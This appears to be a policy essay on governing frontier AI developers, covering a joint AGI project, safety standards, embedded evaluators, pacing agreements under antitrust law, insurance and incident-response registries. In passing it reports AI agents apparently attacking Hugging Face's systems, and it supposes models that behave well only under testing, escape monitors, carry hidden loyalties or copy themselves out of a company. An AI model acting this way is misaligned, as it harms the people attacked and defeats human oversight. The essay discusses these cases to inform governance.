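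Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would speed up AI development at first, but it is meant to give the project a lead long enough to pause when development becomes most dangerous.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide routine matters alone. Major decisions, such as which aims to train into the system and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder would have a kill switch for the data centres. The nine founders would each hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could unlock them.

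The voting rules may protect the other members less than they seem to. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares but could not vote. If they bought the full 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points. That is 67.5 per cent of the vote, just over the two-thirds needed to pass major decisions alone. The founders' separate consent would prevent this, but the draft treaty in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, mentions only the two-thirds vote. That omission would be easy to fix. It would be much harder to persuade the United States to give foreign governments kill switches, and Forethought doubts that it would agree.

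China could join, but not as a founder. Countries that stayed out but stopped frontier training would still get a share of the profits and access to some models, while those that kept training would lose all AI-related trade. If China kept training, one Western project would be racing one or more Chinese ones, and fewer Western rivals would be able to contain a failure. Forethought's author has become more hesitant about the plan since writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

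### One trainer, many builders

In a hybrid design, one project does the pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It also tests the model for catastrophic risks, but the law bars it from selling anything. More than five companies then adapt the model, build products and sell access to them.

This would end the race among Western companies to train ever larger models. It would also prevent the project from charging monopoly prices or spending its profits on political influence, and customers would still have several suppliers.

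But the companies' systems would all start from the same weights, so the hybrid would give up much of the benefit of diversity. If pre-training produced a hidden flaw, every product could inherit it, and the systems would be less able to contain one another's failures. The companies would also still compete during fine-tuning, when developers teach a model most of its refusals, so an attacker could look for the company that did this worst and misuse its model.

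It would also be hard to keep the trainer weak. It would need AI agents to help with its research, and those agents might be the most capable in the world. Banning the trainer from selling them would not stop its leaders from using them.

### What should a standard require?

Amodei has made the most detailed proposals of any company head. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He went further in an essay on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its main proposals:

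- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- outside evaluators inside each company
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further
- possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor

A minimum standard should cover internal use, because a rule that applied only at release would have missed the unreleased prototype behind much of the attack on Hugging Face. It should also include the power to block a model, because the least careful developer may not mind publishing an embarrassing report.

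In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports audited risk reports but doubts that a law could stop xAI, Meta, or even Anthropic from gaming them. Anthropic already has one safety framework that it wrote to comply with California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. If reports are useful mainly when companies write them in good faith, they will do the least to improve the developer with the worst safety practices.

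Tests that don't depend on a developer's good faith are harder to game. A regulator could hire people to spend a fixed number of hours trying to get a model's help with a biological attack, and block its release if they succeeded. This rule might well have caught the weak safeguards that FAR.AI found at Google and xAI. It would do less about misalignment, because a misaligned model might behave well only when tested.

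Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a stricter proposal, a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A ban that worked worldwide would make the number of developers irrelevant, but an American ban alone would leave frontier development to whoever ignored it.

### What is in force at the end of 2026

The United States has no federal safety standard for frontier developers, so the strictest binding rules come from the European Union and individual states.

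| Measure | Position in December 2026 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for large general-purpose models | Models that developers do not offer in Europe |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Models below a computing threshold; no power to block a model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Everything until then |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Every Chinese developer |
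| US-China dialogue | Agreed in September 2026 | Sets no standard for any developer |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer, wherever it is based, must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's threshold is ten times higher. Developers that exceed it and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, but they largely decide what it contains. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a fixed start date for New York's law, which is not yet in force.

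Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord does not include Moonshot or Alibaba, two of the six companies with a claim to be near the frontier. The American and Chinese governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These steps could help the two governments contain an accident, but they do not oblige Moonshot or anyone else to prevent one.

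Thresholds based on training compute may miss the developers that worry people most. Export controls force Chinese companies to use less computing power, and training on another model's answers reduces the amount needed further. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold also exempts increasingly dangerous models. Regulators could avoid this by adding a threshold for what a model can do, such as how well it attacks a simulated company network.

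The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, uses the same threshold as California. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published changes that would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-sponsor had not yet accepted the changes.

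Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which improves the bill's chances there. President Trump could still veto it, and his administration has opposed much milder rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the administration called a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable". That bill died in the state senate even though a Republican had written it.

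### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei proposes that every frontier company embed outside evaluators and give them much the same access as employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, examine its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents. His model is banking, where government supervisors work inside the largest banks with access to their data and staff.

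This could improve three of the four quantities without removing any developer. Before anything went wrong, evaluators might notice that a company was cutting corners. They might have linked the July attack to OpenAI's agents sooner than OpenAI did, which would have helped with containment. Executives who tried to build a hidden loyalty into a model would have to do it in front of people who did not work for them.

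Companies have been slower to give evaluators access than the proposal implies. Thezvi writes that they are letting evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, not showing them everything an employee would see. An evaluator without access to the most secret projects could miss the systems that matter most.

Evaluators may also depend financially on the companies they examine. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It also objects that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from an organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The Accenture contract is the more serious problem, because Anthropic can choose not to renew it. Developers could instead pay a levy to a regulator, which would choose the evaluators.

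No public body is ready for that role. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* gives a figure of $10 million for CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, while Accenture will receive an average of $200 million a year from one company. More money would not solve everything. Like a company's own staff, evaluators would have to rely on AI monitors to check most records, and would miss what the monitors miss.

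The first companies to promise this access, Anthropic and OpenAI, already had the best safety grades. A voluntary scheme like this mostly improves developers that were fairly careful to begin with. Placing evaluators in an unwilling company would require a law.

### Slowing down together

Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits. One type is a checkpoint. For example, if a model could break into computer systems on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety checks before going further. Companies could also cap the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI.

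Fudenberg and Koh describe a related open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,300 computer scientists ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. This request is more modest than calling for a slowdown, and probably wise, because some of those tools do not exist.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* illustrates the difficulty with the 1963 nuclear test ban, which covered explosions in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Likewise, a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks from outside just like one where an AI is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside American companies could tell the difference, but nobody has proposed a practical way to put them inside Chinese ones.

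If only American companies slow down, their lead over China limits how long they can wait. If they built two new generations of models a year and waited 60 to 90 days each time, they would lose at most four to six months of their lead a year. Estimates put the best open models four to nine months behind. The actual loss would be smaller, because developers could use the waiting time for other work and Chinese developers that copy American models would slow down too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants tighter chip controls and action against such copying to protect the lead.

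Support for pacing is broad but weak. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk replied with only three words. Trump refused to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

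### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to train no model above a certain size, a court might treat this like a cartel's agreement to restrict supply. The US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Some kinds, including price-fixing and plain limits on output, are illegal regardless of their motive. For most others, courts apply a "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

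*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classifies as a plain limit on output. A promise to slow down together therefore looks much worse legally than a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable, but the second agreement may not slow anyone down.

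A 1978 Supreme Court case is discouraging for AI developers who might agree to slow down. An association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The court did not accept that competition itself was the danger. AI developers would be making almost the same argument, though with far more at stake.

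An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. Amodei has asked for government mediation or a waiver. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. An exemption would be safest if it covered only published agreements and expired unless Congress renewed it, since companies could otherwise use it to keep out competitors.

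Competition law is much less of an obstacle to a minimum standard. When a government requires every developer to pass the same test, the developers have made no agreement with each other. A company can also give outside evaluators access to its models without consulting its rivals. A law immediately covers any new developer that meets its criteria, without needing the developer's consent as a private agreement would.

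### Do strict rules amount to centralisation?

The LessWrong critic who compared AGI projects to draws from an urn thought that any regulation strict enough to work would amount to centralisation. A regulator that decides when each company may train, what it must test and when it may continue would in effect control frontier development. If so, a minimum standard carries the same danger of concentrated power as a merger.

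But the power to stop a company does not give a regulator control of its AI. Each company keeps its own staff, weights and customers, who may include the government's opponents. Someone planning a coup needs capable systems that obey orders, and being able to block other people's systems does not provide them.

The objection is stronger if officials can apply the rules selectively. A government could approve a friendly company's models and delay everyone else's, which would create a monopoly without a merger. Published tests, deadlines for decisions and appeals to a court would make this harder. Rules could also reduce the number of developers because some fail to meet them. It is good for a careless developer to leave, but dangerous if only one company remains.

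Safety rules alone also do little to prevent the centralisation of power. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how likely various risks were to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave competitive racing a 16.6 per cent chance if no new precautions were taken. They expected practical precautions to reduce that to 10 per cent or less, but still put the chance for the centralisation of power above 10 per cent. These estimates are opinions, and $100 billion is a low bar for a catastrophe, but they suggest that a standard should include measures aimed directly at power, such as checks for hidden loyalties.

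### Standards that only large companies can afford

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants strict rules because its competitors could not afford them. The American Conservative predicts a cartel in which established companies absorb the costs and new ones never get started. It also worries about open-weight developers. The concern is reasonable, because a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 40 per cent of it on a contract like Anthropic's with Accenture.

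The usual way to keep a minimum standard from burdening small companies is to exempt them. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to exempt companies that are not at the frontier, and California's heaviest requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. These exemptions protect most start-ups, which build on other companies' models instead of training their own.

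Revenue is a poor guide to danger, however. A small laboratory that publishes the weights of a highly capable model can increase the risk of misuse more than a large company that sells a weaker one. A better rule would apply the same safety tests to every model above a certain level of capability and use public money to pay for small developers' tests. Paperwork could still vary with a company's size.

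Some developers would probably leave anyway. If they trained their models in much the same way as the leaders, their departure would do little to weaken containment. It would do more to concentrate power, particularly if only one or two companies remained at the frontier.

### Insurance

If an AI company worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, its owners can lose at most a twentieth of that amount. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. It has too little reason to be careful about the worst outcomes, even if it expects the courts to hold it responsible.

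*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes requiring developers to insure themselves against catastrophes. An insurer that would have to pay for the damage has a reason to inspect developers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover reckless ones. But insurance can also make developers less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. The insurer's checks have to outweigh this effect for the requirement to reduce risk.

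Trout wants the insurance requirement to cover only catastrophic risks, because developers already lose customers and face ordinary lawsuits over smaller failures. He would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. He would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because the company would only be moving its own money around.

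A mutual insurer suits the weakest-link problem well. If Google's premiums rise when xAI has an accident, Google has a reason to demand better precautions at xAI. Unlike a competitor running tests from outside, the insurer could make inspection a condition of cover.

Trout finds that insurance works best when developers are liable even if nobody proves they were careless, while Amodei wants liability to depend on fault. Varian's finding that negligence rules suit weakest-link systems, where safety depends on the least careful member, supports Amodei's view. An insurer could narrow the difference between the two approaches by covering only developers that meet a clear standard of care.

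Trout works for an AI insurance company, although the company did not fund the research. The proposal's main weakness is that nobody has enough experience of AI catastrophes to price insurance against them. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed the economy, either. Insurance is therefore better suited to a very large hacking attack than to a takeover by misaligned AI.

### Planning for failure

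Most company safety policies describe how to prevent a disaster. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that they neglect what developers, governments and others should do together after one happens. A company pays for its own preparations but everyone shares the benefit, so companies prepare too little. A company may also prefer to keep its plans vague, because a clear promise limits its choices later.

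Other dangerous industries have solved parts of this problem. Nuclear operators describe accidents on a common scale, so they don't have to argue about terms during an accident. International health rules require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself. AI developers, cloud companies, power operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would prompt them to act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act as promised.

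In July, Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. A shared plan could have required every developer to check its running agents within hours of such an announcement. The check would have been very little work for companies whose agents were not involved.

Response plans are one of the few measures that directly improve containment. They become more useful as the number of developers grows, because each developer files one plan with a registry instead of making a separate agreement with every other developer. Nobody has tested the idea on AI companies, and written plans often fail in a real emergency, so the registry would need to run regular drills. Parts of the plans would also have to stay secret, because an attacker could use them to learn what defenders would do first.

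Chinese developers would be easier to include in a minimum standard than in a slowdown. Beijing and Washington could use their new incident channel to agree on how to report an escaped system and who would shut down the machines it was using. Neither country would have to give up any progress in AI.
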